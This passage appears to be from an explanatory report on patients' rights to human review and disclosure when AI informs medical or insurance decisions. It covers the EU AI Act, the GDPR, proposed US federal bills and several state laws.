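The EU's AI Act gives most of its oversight duties to makers and users of AI. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and reverse their outputs. Article 26 requires hospitals that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties can benefit patients but don't entitle them to demand a review. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that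 the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 does give individuals a right, but only to an explanation. It covers most of the Act's listed uses, including emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but van Kolfschooten notes that it excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. A patient denied a publicly funded service through software might be able to demand an explanation, but the woman given the retinal all-clear probably could not.

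### Who can call in a human in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. The *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, would require employers to let clinicians promptly override an AI's output when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers couldn't dismiss, demote or otherwise punish clinicians for doing so. An employer that retaliated could face a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times as much for repeat violations. The bill also covers clinicians who decide coverage for insurers.

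Some of its provisions would help clinicians raise doubts with people who can investigate the system. Each employer would need a committee that had at least as many non-managers as managers, met at least quarterly and suggested improvements. The employer would have to review feedback about outputs that staff often override. It generally couldn't share override data that identified an individual clinician, but it could still examine how well the AI performed.

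The bill's override rules give patients no trigger of their own. A patient could tell her doctor about a doubt, but the doctor would decide whether to act on it. The bill also wouldn't protect professionals from malpractice claims over an override, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. The site's record from February 2026 shows no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate health committee on the same day.

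Arizona's HB 2175 requires review even if no one objects. Before an insurer denies care as not medically necessary, its medical director must review the denial individually and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This protects patients who wouldn't know how to object. But the reviewer works for the insurer and acts before the patient has seen the decision. The patient still needs an appeal to respond to it, as in Medicare Advantage.

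The proposed Doctors Not AI Act would set a similar rule nationally. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that a licensed clinician with relevant expertise would have to make every medical-necessity denial. Insurers would also have to tell patients whether AI was involved.

The same article describes the PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy. It would divide oversight of medical AI between two federal agencies, let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, and create a way to pay for AI-based services. The committee is accepting comments until 1 December. Stand for Health Freedom (2026), an advocacy group, has asked the committee to add a right to "meaningful human review" of consequential medical and coverage decisions, and a right to decline autonomous AI services without penalty. These requests suggest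 that the draft doesn't adequately provide for either.

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed letting consumers challenge consequential decisions affected by AI and receive timely review by a qualified human, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). So far the proposal is a framework for legislation, not a bill.

Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Holland & Knight report that Democrats will then control the Senate and that Cassidy is leaving his post as chair of the health committee. These changes may improve the prospects of the Right to Override Act, whose sponsor, Edward Markey, is a Democrat, but they make the future of Cassidy's draft less certain.

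### Patients who don't know that an AI decided

If a patient thinks a doctor made a decision that an AI made, she can't ask for human review of the AI's decision, and her silence can't count as giving up a hearing. Ursin and colleagues argue that failing to tell patients about the AI is unethical and may amount to deceit. They also found no consensus that the law in the United States or the EU requires doctors to disclose it, although a US doctor may have to if the patient asks.

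European law fills part of this gap. Under the GDPR, organisations must tell people about solely automated decisions covered by Article 22 and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Van Kolfschooten says it is unclear whether health professionals must disclose their use of AI at every step of a medical decision. Article 26 of the AI Act will require users of certain high-risk systems to tell people that AI is making or assisting decisions about them, but this duty applies to the uses listed in the Act, not to medical devices in general.

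American rules depend on the state and on what the AI does. Texas lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they disclose it to patients and meet other conditions, according to the AMA. California requires a disclaimer on some AI-generated messages to patients, as Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare* (2026) explains. A Rhode Island law that took effect in June 2026 requires providers to tell patients when AI takes notes during a visit. Mondaq's *Rhode Island Becomes First State To Require AI Scribe Disclosure* (2026) notes that the law doesn't cover AI that helps to read scans or make clinical decisions.

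CMS said in a roadmap published on 13 November that patients should be informed about clinical AI and consent to its use. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes the roadmap as aspirational and non-binding, though it may lead to regulations.

A line in a consent form may not be enough, since some of Schaffernak and colleagues' participants couldn't correctly say how the doctor had used AI right after reading about it. Disclosure would be more useful next to the result, where the patient can act on it. The retinal service could write: "Software graded your photographs. No doctor has looked at them. You can ask for one here." If the message reads only "Your screening result is normal", the woman with the repaired retina may assume that an ophthalmologist has seen her photographs and knows about her operation, and so see no reason to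 ask.
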